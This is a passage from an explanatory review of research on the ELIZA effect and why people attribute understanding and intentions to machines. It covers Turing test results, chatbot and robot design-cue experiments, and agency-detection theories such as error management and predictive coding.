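Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23 per cent of games, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had guessed every time. This figure may overstate how often they believed ELIZA was human, because some of their errors may have been guesses. In the extreme case, judges recognised ELIZA in 54 per cent of games and guessed in the other 46 per cent. Half of those guesses would be wrong, which would produce the 23 per cent without any judge being convinced that ELIZA was human. The human witness may also have caused some errors. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023)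 reports an earlier test with only one witness at a time, in which judges accepted real people as human in only 66 per cent of conversations, and ELIZA in 22 per cent.

ELIZA did worse when judges talked to it for longer. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new online participants and fifteen-minute games. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that these judges chose ELIZA as the human 17 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent among the earlier online participants. They still chose GPT-5 and LLaMA, both with a persona, 59 and 56 per cent of the time. This fits Weizenbaum's expectation that people eventually become unable to explain away ELIZA's replies, though the fifteen-minute judges were also different people.

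The judges' questioning resembled ordinary conversation more than an examination. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some said only that they could "just tell".

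Judges asked whether a witness was human in 19 per cent of games. Weizenbaum's original script would answer "Are you human" with "Why are you interested in whether I am human or not", which sounds like someone dodging the question. Verdicts were among the most accurate when judges cited how a witness handled questions, such as always replying with another question.

All of this measures whether people mistake a machine for a person, which is only part of the ELIZA effect. A judge who correctly picks out the machine may still think it understood every word.

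### What changes with language models

To apply Hofstadter's definition, we have to know how much understanding is warranted. For ELIZA, anyone can settle this by reading the script. Weizenbaum also proposed testing whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. If a man says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife, a listener who understands him can tentatively infer that he is divorced or widowed. ELIZA cannot make this inference because it discards nearly everything it reads.

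Current language models routinely draw conclusions of this kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that they have substantial functional understanding in particular areas, including multi-step reasoning, but that it is a mistake to infer from this that they have agency, feelings or humanlike understanding. It describes the opposite mistake as inferring that a program which predicts the next word must be manipulating symbols without any access to meaning. So a user who says that a language model understood a question is not obviously repeating the error of ELIZA's users.

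In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) examines the argument that a language model cannot believe or want anything because it is "just" a statistical algorithm. Shevlin considers this too quick because, as with the chess computer, knowing how a system works does not automatically make a psychological description redundant. Some mental concepts may depend on how a system is built, but Shevlin thinks belief and desire depend on it less, and suggests that it may be reasonable to attribute both to language models in a limited way and as a matter of degree. Freire and colleagues discuss a related argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that language models differ from ELIZA, with its superficial cues, because they can sustain dialogue that seems intentional.

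These arguments make some attributions more defensible, but they do not show that users attribute the right amount of understanding and intent. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. In another study, roughly two-thirds of participants gave a probability above zero that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The second figure includes even those who answered 1 per cent, and both figures concern experience rather than plans or intentions.

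*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents, even while acknowledging that the agents had none. They did this most reliably when the system produced language and responded to what the user had just said.

The fact that a conversation program responds may do as much to make people see understanding and intent as the words it uses. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants of about one year watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps. When the box later turned to one side, the infants looked that way too, as if following its gaze, although it had said nothing meaningful. Gifu University's reactive chair also seemed purposeful because it responded to people, but a language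 model can respond to exactly what they said.

### When a program explains itself

If a user had asked ELIZA why it was sorry, it would have returned a stock question such as "Why do you ask?", whereas a language model generates a first-person reason that fits the conversation. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. Its replies included statements that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and sought a lawyer to represent it.

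Lemoine asked LaMDA leading questions. Reinecke and colleagues quote one in which he tells LaMDA that he assumes "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asks whether this is true. He supplied the desire himself, as ELIZA's user supplied the wish to conceal. ELIZA could only turn the suggestion back into a question, but a language model can produce a reply that affirms it and adds details the user never thought of, which then looks to the user like independent testimony.

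A stated motive is a strong cue because, among people, it is often the best evidence available. Someone who sees a stranger running can only guess why, until the stranger says that the last bus is about to leave. When a language model states a motive, there are other explanations. The text it learned from is full of people giving reasons for what they do, so a plausible reason is a likely continuation whether or not it describes what produced the model's behaviour. Companies also train their models to be agreeable to talk to, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that this training and the design of chat interfaces both encourage reassuring first-person replies. Denials are no better as evidence, because a company can train a model to say that it has no goals whether or not that is true.

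Jones and Bergen found that asking witnesses about human experiences was among the judges' least effective strategies. They suggest that models can imitate such answers easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. The models' accounts of their own lives were false, yet judges often preferred them to a real person's. Fluency and detail evidently do not help people tell which of a model's accounts of itself are true, though these results do not show that all such accounts are false.

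### Whether seeing intent helps people predict a model

Treating a language model as if it wanted something can help predict what it will say. The experimenters had instructed the models to seem human, so a judge who suspected that a witness was "trying to convince me that it's human" would have been right about the goal, whether the witness was a language model or a person. The judge could have predicted from this that the witness would deny being a machine and might pretend not to know obscure facts. The same suspicion about ELIZA would have been wrong, since its script gives the same kind of answer to "Are you human" as to "Are you hungry". Whether advanced models also have aims that nobody gave them is a separate dispute.

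*Beyond Anthropomorphism (2026)* restates Dennett's case for attributing intentions, but also describes how doing so goes wrong with language models. Users who discuss their health or sexuality with a chatbot may expect empathy that the system cannot reliably provide.

A correct prediction about a chatbot encourages further predictions, which may be wrong. A student who treats a chatbot as a helpful tutor will correctly expect it to explain a point again in simpler words, but may also expect it to have read the articles it cites. Reinecke and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4, a model from 2023, in which between 11 and 43 per cent of the references it supplied did not exist, depending on the request. They think that seeing a chatbot as humanlike could motivate students, as humanlike illustrations in teaching materials sometimes do, but could also lead them to trust what it makes up.

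*AI and World Models (2026)* calls the habit of inferring mental states in anything that can converse a major problem for the use of AI. It proposes giving the program a model of its users, so that the program can predict what they will conclude from an answer before they see it. It also notes that companies might not want this, since people use chatbots partly because they believe there is a mind on the other side.

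## Faces, names, voices and other surface cues

The way a machine moves or answers gives some evidence about what it is doing, but its name does not. If the owner of a heating controller calls it Doris and sticks a smiling face on its case, it will go on heating the same room as before. So people who see more purpose in a machine after someone gives it a name, a face or a voice, without changing its behaviour, have learned nothing new about its goals.

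Experiments on these cues measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse, and most measure only ratings of mind or trust, not attributions of purpose. Passengers rate a self-driving car's mind when they call it clever, trust it when they let it drive their children to school, and attribute a particular purpose to it when they say it took the back road to avoid the police. They can do any one of these without the others.

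### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The mind in the machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter read them a script about its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice reading almost the same script.

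After about six minutes, people rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. The ordinary car averaged 2.6, the unnamed self-driving car 5.9, and Iris, the self-driving car with a name and voice, 7.3. The gap between the two self-driving cars was 0.65 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen Iris driver would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen driver of the unnamed car about 68 per cent of the time. The gap between the ordinary car and the unnamed self-driving car was more than twice as large, at 1.44 standard deviations, so the car's abilities mattered more than its name and voice.

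The evidence on trust is less clear. When asked directly, Iris drivers did not report significantly more trust than drivers of the unnamed car (p = 0.14). On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Iris drivers stayed calmer, judging by their heart rates and by how startled they looked to students who watched the videos (d = 0.68). Waytz and colleagues found more trust overall (d = 0.48) when they combined these measures with the questionnaire. That result depends on counting calmness as trust, and a pleasant voice might relax passengers who have no opinion about the car's driving.

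The voice also gave Iris drivers a reason to rate the car more highly. Both groups heard a human voice announce upcoming events, but it was the experimenter's in one group and seemed to be the car's in the other. The announcements made the car appear to anticipate events, which was one of the things people rated, although the recordings played at fixed points on the course. The experimenters added the name, gender and voice together, so we also can't tell how much each contributed.

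### Hearing words instead of reading them

Other experiments isolate the effect of the voice by keeping the words the same. Waytz and colleagues cite work by Schroeder and Epley in which people rated a person as more thoughtful and rational after hearing a recording of an interview than after reading the transcript.

A human voice can also lead people to think a human wrote a computer's words. In related experiments, people were more likely to think that a human had written a speech if they heard an actor read it than if they read it themselves, whether the real author was a human or a computer. The actor's voice is good evidence that the actor is human, but not that a human wrote the speech.

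This resembles the mistake of a judge who takes ELIZA for a person. It does not show that a listener will attribute any particular aim to the author. Someone who hears a speech about taxes may decide that a human wrote it and still not know whether the author wanted to persuade voters or pass an exam.

### Names, photographs and manner in chatbots

More recent experiments with chatbots have separated some of the cues that the Iris experiment combined. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either the name David or a bot code, and its picture showed either a person or a computer. It either made friendly small talk or used distant, procedural language. The experiment tested all eight combinations, and participants rated how humanlike the chatbot was on a seven-point scale.

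| Cue | Average rating, human version | Average rating, machine version | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.18 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.13 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.005 |

The name made practically no difference, and the effect of the photograph was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The chatbot's design accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The rest came from other sources, such as differences between the people themselves.

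None of the cues significantly changed how much people trusted the chatbot's competence or goodwill. Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, because people who rated the chatbot as more humanlike also tended to trust its competence (correlation 0.39) and goodwill (0.59) more. But each person gave all these ratings just after one conversation, and someone who enjoyed it might have rated everything highly. The names, pictures and styles were randomly assigned, so comparing them gives better evidence of their effects, and that comparison shows no sign that they directly increased trust.

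Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found a similar result with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version of a GPT-4o chatbot had a human emoji and a name, varied its response speed, and wrote in an informal, warm and empathetic style. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, factual replies. People rated the most humanlike version about 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, but did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

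Participants then played a game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). A further test ruled out an average difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. Participants did write more messages to the humanlike version (d = 0.25), so they noticed the design and responded to it.

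The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the humanlike presentation without the extra warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, so people might respond differently to a humanlike chatbot that gives medical advice.

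In an earlier part of the same research, people's answers depended heavily on the question. After talking to a chatbot for about four minutes, 75 per cent of 1,100 people in ten countries chose one of the two ratings at the "conscious" end of the scale. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not human, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether it understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent).

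### Robots that look more or less human

Children seem to consider a robot's appearance when deciding what mental states it has. Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, showed still pictures of robots to Italian children aged five, seven and nine and analysed answers from 144 of them. Half saw NAO, a small robot with legs, fingers and a simple face. The other half saw Robovie, which has wheels, arms without hands and a more mechanical head. Every child also saw a picture of a person. For each picture, the children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about perception, emotion, imagination, knowledge, and intentions and desires.

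Children in the NAO group attributed more mental states than those in the Robovie group, averaging 3.98 out of 5 per category compared with 3.4 (partial η² = 0.238, a large effect). These averages must include the answers about the person, because the average for the robots alone was only 2.7. The difference between the two robots may therefore be larger than these averages show. The older children distinguished between NAO and Robovie, while five-year-olds attributed many mental states to both.

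Intentions and desires received the highest scores of the five categories. A child can agree that NAO has desires without saying what it wants, so these scores do not show that the children attributed a particular purpose to it. The children saw only a picture, so they had no behaviour to explain by a particular desire.

Appearance may also affect what people think a robot can detect. In *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots*, Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues (2025) showed people a seven-second video of either a lifelike android or a small, mechanical-looking robot, and told them either that it had AI or that a person was operating it remotely. People then rated how well the robot could understand things like the enjoyment of food. In all four conditions, those who thought it had better senses credited it with more understanding. This correlation suggests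 that people may treat a robot's looks as evidence of what it can do, but it does not establish that adding eyes or a nose would change what people think it understands. It is reasonable to guess that a robot with eyes can see, although the guess may be wrong.

### What people read about a machine beforehand

A description can change people's opinion of a robot before the robot does anything. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) showed 77 people online the same picture of the robot NAO with one of two descriptions. Both were meant to convey the same facts, but one made the robot sound as if it had more of a mind. People who read that version rated the robot's mental capacities substantially higher (d = 0.76).

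In a second online experiment, 62 people watched videos of the robot NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. In one version, the robot said "we", looked at its partner, waved, varied its phrases and said it enjoyed the game. In the other, it spoke in the third person, looked only at the puzzle and announced that the user was the 27th person to play. Participants rated the sociable version higher on mind (d = 0.82). The researchers had excluded 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey because they failed attention checks, so the remaining participants were unusually attentive.

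The researchers then combined the descriptions and behaviours in a live experiment at Uppsala University. Ninety-nine people read one of the descriptions and played the puzzle with the robot. Neither the description nor the robot's manner had a significant effect on their ratings, perhaps because playing a whole game with the robot gave people much more information about it than a paragraph of text did.

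The live experiment did not reproduce the online effects of these cues, but it also did not establish that the effects disappear when people meet a robot. The average live rating was 2.50 with the description that suggested more of a mind and 2.31 with the other. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Wallkötter and colleagues also tested whether the effects differed between the online and live settings. The difference fell just short of significance for the description (p = 0.069) and was not significant for the robot's manner (p = 0.107).

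Descriptions of ordinary products have had weaker effects. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared trust in products described in humanlike and neutral terms. When the humanlike wording presented a product as thinking or knowing, people favoured it in 56.5 per cent of 642 choices about which product they would personally trust. When the wording presented the product as an agent that acts for itself, they favoured it in 47.3 per cent of 628 choices, which was not significantly different from an even split.

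### Saying "I" and "we"

Experimenters usually change other things along with a pronoun, so its separate effect is hard to determine. The NAO robot that said "we" also waved and claimed to enjoy the game, and the friendly chatbot that recommended investments also made small talk. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues that varied both the wording of a language model's answers and how it presented them. People who saw the model as more humanlike considered its information more accurate, but this again links two of their own judgments and does not isolate the effect of the word "I".

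First-person statements can reduce trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated simulated chatbots. They found those instructed to behave like companions slightly less likable and trusted their competence slightly less. Trust was also lower when a chatbot made claims about its own reasoning or its relationship with the user. Reminders that it was an AI similarly reduced trust in its competence. These statements differ in much more than their pronouns, and a user may reasonably distrust a program that claims to be a friend.

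### A robot that paid people to eat a cookie

None of these results shows what people thought a machine was trying to do. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, came closer by studying when people suspect a robot of having a hidden reason for a generous offer. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, a NAO robot on a table called out to passers-by and said it had cookies left over from having food with its friends. It offered some people a cookie and others a cookie plus two dollars if they ate it. A young man made the same offers to other passers-by. Online, 466 Americans read about one of these offers, saw a photograph of the robot or the man, and said what they would do.

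People were less likely to accept an offer when it included an extra two dollars. The percentages below come from the researchers' statistical model and count anyone who took the cookie, even if they refused the money.

| Who made the offer | Accepted a cookie (%) | Accepted a cookie with $2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, in person | 61 | 30 |
| Man, in person | 65 | 24 |
| Robot, online | 53 | 40 |
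| Man, online | 26 | 12 |

Lebrun and colleagues explain this with "phantom costs". People expect others to look after their own interests, so when someone is generous without a good reason, they imagine a hidden catch, such as a poisoned cookie. In person, 7 of the 56 people whom the robot offered only a cookie gave such suspicions as a reason for their choice, compared with 28 of the 60 whom it also offered money. Online, the money raised agreement that the robot had "hidden reasons" from 2.84 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.78). For the man, agreement rose from 3.32 to 5.08 (d = 1.22).

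This is better evidence that people attribute a purpose to the robot than a rating of how humanlike it looks, because the suspicion went along with refusing free food and money. But the average rating of 3.97 is almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so people were, on average, undecided about whether the robot had hidden reasons. Some may also have suspected the robot's owner. It is unclear how seriously the online participants took the story. When the offer was only a cookie, they rated the robot's explanation about as good as the man's, although a NAO robot does not eat with friends. They may have been playing along, as people do with a cartoon character.

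The passers-by who suspected a hidden reason were also right, because an experimenter sitting a few metres away was controlling the robot for a study they hadn't been told about. Nine people guessed that it was a study, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Someone who thought the cookie was poisoned had correctly suspected a hidden purpose but misidentified it. The people who stopped were also self-selected, because 388 others noticed the robot and kept walking, compared with 17 who ignored the man.

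Adding two dollars changed what the robot did, so the money was not a surface cue. The comparison between the robot and the man is closer to a test of surface cues, because both made the same offer in the same words. When the offer included money, people suspected the man of hidden reasons more than they suspected the robot (d = 0.77). That may be sensible, since people have far more experience of men with ulterior motives than of robots with them. Seeing the robot in person instead of in a photograph did not significantly change how often people accepted its offers.

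There is evidence that an unexplained offer can make people suspect a robot's motives, but these experiments do not show that a face, name, voice, pronoun or description changes which purpose people attribute to a machine. To test the effect of a face, experimenters could have NAO and Robovie each offer people a cookie and two dollars, then ask them why they think the robot made the offer.

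## Why people might over-attribute

Experiments on movement, words and surface features show which cues lead people to see purposes in machines, but not why people respond to those cues so readily. Perhaps missing an agent was once far more dangerous than imagining one. People may also see the agents they expect to see, or attribute human motives to things when they want company or badly want to understand something. Much of this research began as an attempt to explain belief in gods and ghosts, so many of the experiments test how people detect a hidden agent rather than how they explain a machine they can see.

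### Better safe than sorry

As Andersen (2019) recounts in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that religious belief is a by-product of people's tendency to mistake ambiguous things for humanlike agents. Guthrie argued that someone in the woods who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little compared with someone who makes the opposite mistake. The psychologist Justin Barrett later named the supposed mental mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device, which would lead people to judge, on very weak evidence, that an agent rather than a mindless cause is present or responsible. Guthrie thought people try out humanlike explanations almost everywhere, while Barrett expected the device to be most active when people feel that they are hunting or may be hunted.

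The reasoning behind the device comes from error management theory, which Haselton and Nettle (2006) set out in *The Paranoid Optimist*. If one of two mistakes was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one.

Suppose someone hears a rustle in the bushes and must decide whether to run. Let p be the probability that a predator made the noise. Running from nothing is a false alarm, and staying put when there is a predator is a miss. Running turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The expected cost of staying is p × C_miss. Running is the better choice when

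p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. Someone who rightly believes that the chance is 2 per cent should therefore run, because the expected harm is 0.98 units from running and 1.98 units from staying. In 98 per cent of such cases, that person will run when there is no predator.

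Haselton and Nettle's example is about snakes and sticks. Suppose that failing to notice a snake is 50 times as harmful as moving away from a stick. A walker should then step back whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 51, or just under 2 per cent. If sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, the chance starts at 10 per cent. If the walker then sees a shape that sticks are five times as likely as snakes to have, the chance falls to 1 in 46, about 2.2 per cent, and the walker should still step back.

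Even a modest difference in how harmful the two mistakes are changes the threshold. It is 50 per cent if they are equally harmful, 33 per cent if a miss is twice as harmful as the other mistake, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as harmful.

Error management theory can also predict that people will see too little intention in others. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child. If being deserted would harm her much more than losing a willing partner, she should demand strong evidence of his commitment. So the theory predicts that people will see too much purpose in machines only if seeing too little was the more harmful mistake in whatever situations shaped the tendency.

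### Biased actions and biased beliefs

A person can run from a possible predator while accurately believing that the chance of one is only 2 per cent. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, complain that supporters of error management theory often overlook this. Haselton and Nettle, for example, define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", which would mean that the runner believes there is a predator. McKay and Efferson count a belief as biased only if it differs systematically from what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. They compare biased action to coughing. People often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than disease, and explaining this doesn't require assuming a mistaken estimate of the risk.

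A person with accurate beliefs can already run whenever running is worthwhile, so exaggerating the danger brings no benefit and may cause problems in other situations. McKay and Efferson conclude that evolution would favour exaggerated beliefs only if something prevented accurate ones. Accurate reasoning might need too much brain circuitry, for example, but they leave that question to others.

This distinction affects what we can infer from how people behave around machines. Someone who jumps out of the way of a robot lawnmower may think it very unlikely that the mower is chasing anybody. The players who steered clear of the darts in the wolfpack experiment may also have been taking an easy precaution. But caution doesn't explain why someone would tick a box saying that a robot has intentions, since ticking the box protects nobody. Error management could explain that answer only through a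 biased belief.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) varied error costs and hints of agency separately in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. Their 670 participants in Zurich guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that the chance of red was one third. Each first saw a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. A red signal should raise the probability of red from 33 to 43 per cent, and a blue signal should lower it to 25 per cent.

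When either mistake cost 6 Swiss francs, red was the better guess only if its probability was above 50 per cent. Someone who relied only on the signal and reasoned correctly would therefore guess blue whichever signal appeared. In other sessions, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 francs, which lowered the threshold to 6/(6 + 12), or 33 per cent, and made red the better guess after a red signal. The change raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 per cent. Red was still the less likely colour, but people could have guessed it more often without any distorted belief.

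To trigger agency detection, the experimenters changed how some of the instructions described the red state. They wrote "We will punish you" or "We will reward you" where the neutral version said that the participant's income would fall or rise. If people are especially wary of unseen agents, the new wording should have produced more red guesses, but it had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against the device, because the wording was mild and referred to experimenters whom everyone already knew about. The estimate was also imprecise. With equal costs and no view of other people's guesses, the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of 6.5.

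People might also acquire biased beliefs by learning. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, argues that people learn from experience and from their culture which mistakes are harmful, and adjust how much evidence they demand. Fox uses women's scepticism about men's commitment as an example, because women who are past the menopause or keen on a committed relationship do not show it. Fox accepts that people may inherit sensory biases, such as hearing approaching sounds as closer than receding ones. If Fox is right, a factory worker who has been struck by a robot arm might be quicker to see intent in robot arms than a colleague who has not.

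### Separating bias from poor discrimination

Laboratory tests of agency detection often ask people whether a noisy display or recording contains a person. Answering yes is a hit if a person is there and a false alarm if nobody is. Someone who gives many false alarms may be inclined to see people, or may just be bad at telling people from noise. Researchers therefore calculate sensitivity, the ability to tell people from noise, separately from response bias, a tendency to favour one answer.

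Both calculations first convert percentages into z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve. On this scale, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). Response bias is c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A judge with a negative c leans towards yes, and one with a positive c towards no. The table applies the formulas to three invented judges.

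| Judge | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Leans towards yes | 98 | 50 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Leans towards no | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

All three are about equally good at telling people from noise, although one raises 25 times as many false alarms as another. If people have a hyperactive agency detection device, their response criterion, c, should be negative, and should fall further when they are frightened or the evidence is poor.

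Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested the effect of fear in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, which reports six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants looked for a walking figure made of moving dots among other dots, after seeing threatening pictures or while hearing horror music. In another, they tried to hear a person through noise, with a virtual-reality scene of a dark basement to frighten them. In the remaining experiment, they judged whether the movements of geometrical figures were intentional while horror music played.

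None of the threats increased false detections of people or intentions. In all five experiments on detecting a person, participants generally leaned towards answering that nobody was there, the opposite of what the device should produce. They lost nothing by missing a dot figure, so they had no practical reason to err on the side of yes, but an evolved bias in their beliefs about whether someone was there should have appeared anyway.

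Stronger threats might have had an effect, since someone who hears horror music in a university laboratory knows that nothing will attack. Maij and colleagues also chose their sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect (d = 0.77), so they could have missed a small one. They cite some contrary evidence. In one earlier experiment, people prone to anxiety were more likely to report hearing speech that wasn't there after they had seen threatening pictures. In another, people were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake while fearful music was playing.

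Andersen raises a more general problem for the device. Early humans had to coordinate precisely to hunt large animals, and it is hard to see how they could have done so if they kept detecting agents that were not there. Supporters of the device have not explained in detail how it works, so it is difficult to say when it should go wrong.

### Seeing what one expects

Andersen's own explanation has no special device for agents. On this account, the brain continually predicts what the senses will report and works out the likely causes by something close to Bayes' rule:

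P(agent | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | agent) × P(agent).

The last term is how likely the person thought it was that an agent was present, before seeing or hearing anything. The worse the evidence, the more the person relies on this expectation. Andersen imagines someone whose shoe bumps into something in the dark. The person will probably experience it as a snake if they are in a snake pit and as a stone if they are in a stone quarry.

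Suppose two walkers pass a pond where nobody is standing. Beforehand, one thought there was a 75 per cent chance of meeting someone there, and the other thought 25 per cent. On a clear day, what they see might be 30 times as likely if the place is deserted as if someone is there, so their estimates drop to about 9 and 1 per cent. In thick mist, what they see may be equally likely either way, so their estimates stay at 75 and 25 per cent, and only the first walker is likely to mistake a post for a person.

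If expectation leads people to see agents that aren't there, it should also lead them to see other things they expect. Andersen proposed asking people to look for tumbleweed in a misty virtual landscape that contains none. If expectation is responsible, they should see more tumbleweed in mist than in clear air. There is no reason to expect this difference if the errors come from a mental device that detects only agents.

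Supporting evidence comes from a helmet that the neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed could make people sense a presence by applying weak magnetic fields. Swedish researchers borrowed his equipment and found that unusual experiences were no more common when it was on than when it was off. The wearers' suggestibility predicted who had them. A Danish team later gave people a fake helmet, told them it would make them feel a presence, and deprived them of most sights and sounds. Andersen reports that this was enough to produce the experience.

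In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) manipulated how often their 74 participants expected to see a human walker in displays of moving dots. They told some participants that 75 per cent of the displays would contain a walker and told the rest that 25 per cent would. The true figure was 50 per cent for everyone. Each two-second display showed either a walker made of 12 dots or the same dots scrambled, with 24 to 192 other moving dots as noise. The group told to expect more walkers also saw more of them in a short practice session.

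Participants who expected more walkers answered yes more readily. The gap between the groups was large even with the least noise (d = 0.79) and about twice as large with the most (d = 1.55), as Andersen's account predicts. In earlier experiments, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) had also linked false detections to expectation and unreliable evidence in virtual reality, as had Szymanek, Hohol and colleagues (2024) with voices.

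Noise itself made both groups more likely to answer no, which led to more misses. This is a problem for the hyperactive device, which should detect more people when a display is ambiguous. It is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Andersen's account, under which someone who expects a walker 75 per cent of the time should nearly always say yes when the display is too noisy to be informative. Perhaps participants answered no whenever no figure stood out.

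It is also unclear whether expectation changed what people saw or only how they answered. Someone who believes the 75 per cent figure can sensibly say yes when in doubt, without having seen a walker. Expectation had almost no effect on the answers of the 26 participants who had guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point. This is easier to explain if expectation affects a decision that people can revise, though these participants may have stopped believing the percentages.

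In *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, Sasaki and Cohen (2019) replied to Andersen, defending the view that people detect agents with a specialised mechanism that culture helps to shape. Some specialisation seems likely, since newborn babies and chicks respond to the movement of living things. But a mechanism that specialises in detecting agents could still rarely mistake other things for agents.

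### Unpredictable machines and lonely owners

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism that addresses why a familiar computer seems to acquire a mind of its own when it crashes. Danger and expectation do not obviously explain this. The theory's three factors are elicited agent knowledge, effectance motivation and sociality motivation.

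Elicited agent knowledge is the knowledge that a thing brings to mind. People know a great deal about humans, especially themselves, and they fall back on that knowledge when something is unfamiliar or looks and moves like a human. Children do this more than adults, and do it less as they learn how other things work. Effectance motivation is the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Explaining puzzling behaviour by human motives can seem to satisfy this desire because it makes the behaviour intelligible. Sociality motivation is the desire for company. Lonely people tend to see more humanlike qualities in their pets and gadgets, and in one experiment, making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more humanlike.

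The effectance factor is the most relevant to malfunctioning machines, and Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. Among 49 students, those who had more trouble with their computers were more likely to say that the machine appeared to have a mind of its own (correlation 0.52). A second group of 63 were asked whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and the correlation was 0.34. These correlations don't show that malfunctions cause the impression, because people who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and be more likely to describe them in these terms.

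For a better test, the researchers described 30 gadgets to 32 people and varied only whether each gadget was predictable. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock on wheels. In the predictable version, owners could program Clocky to run away or jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. The researchers told people to take the questions literally and asked to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

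On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was consistent (d = 1.03), but both averages were close to "not at all". Unpredictability made people slightly less firm in denying that the gadgets had minds, but on average they still denied it.

The researchers then scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated similar gadgets. Thinking about the unpredictable ones produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that is active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues took this to suggest that the ratings might be more than figurative. But the same region is also involved in processing rewards and prediction errors, so its activity does not show what the participants believed.

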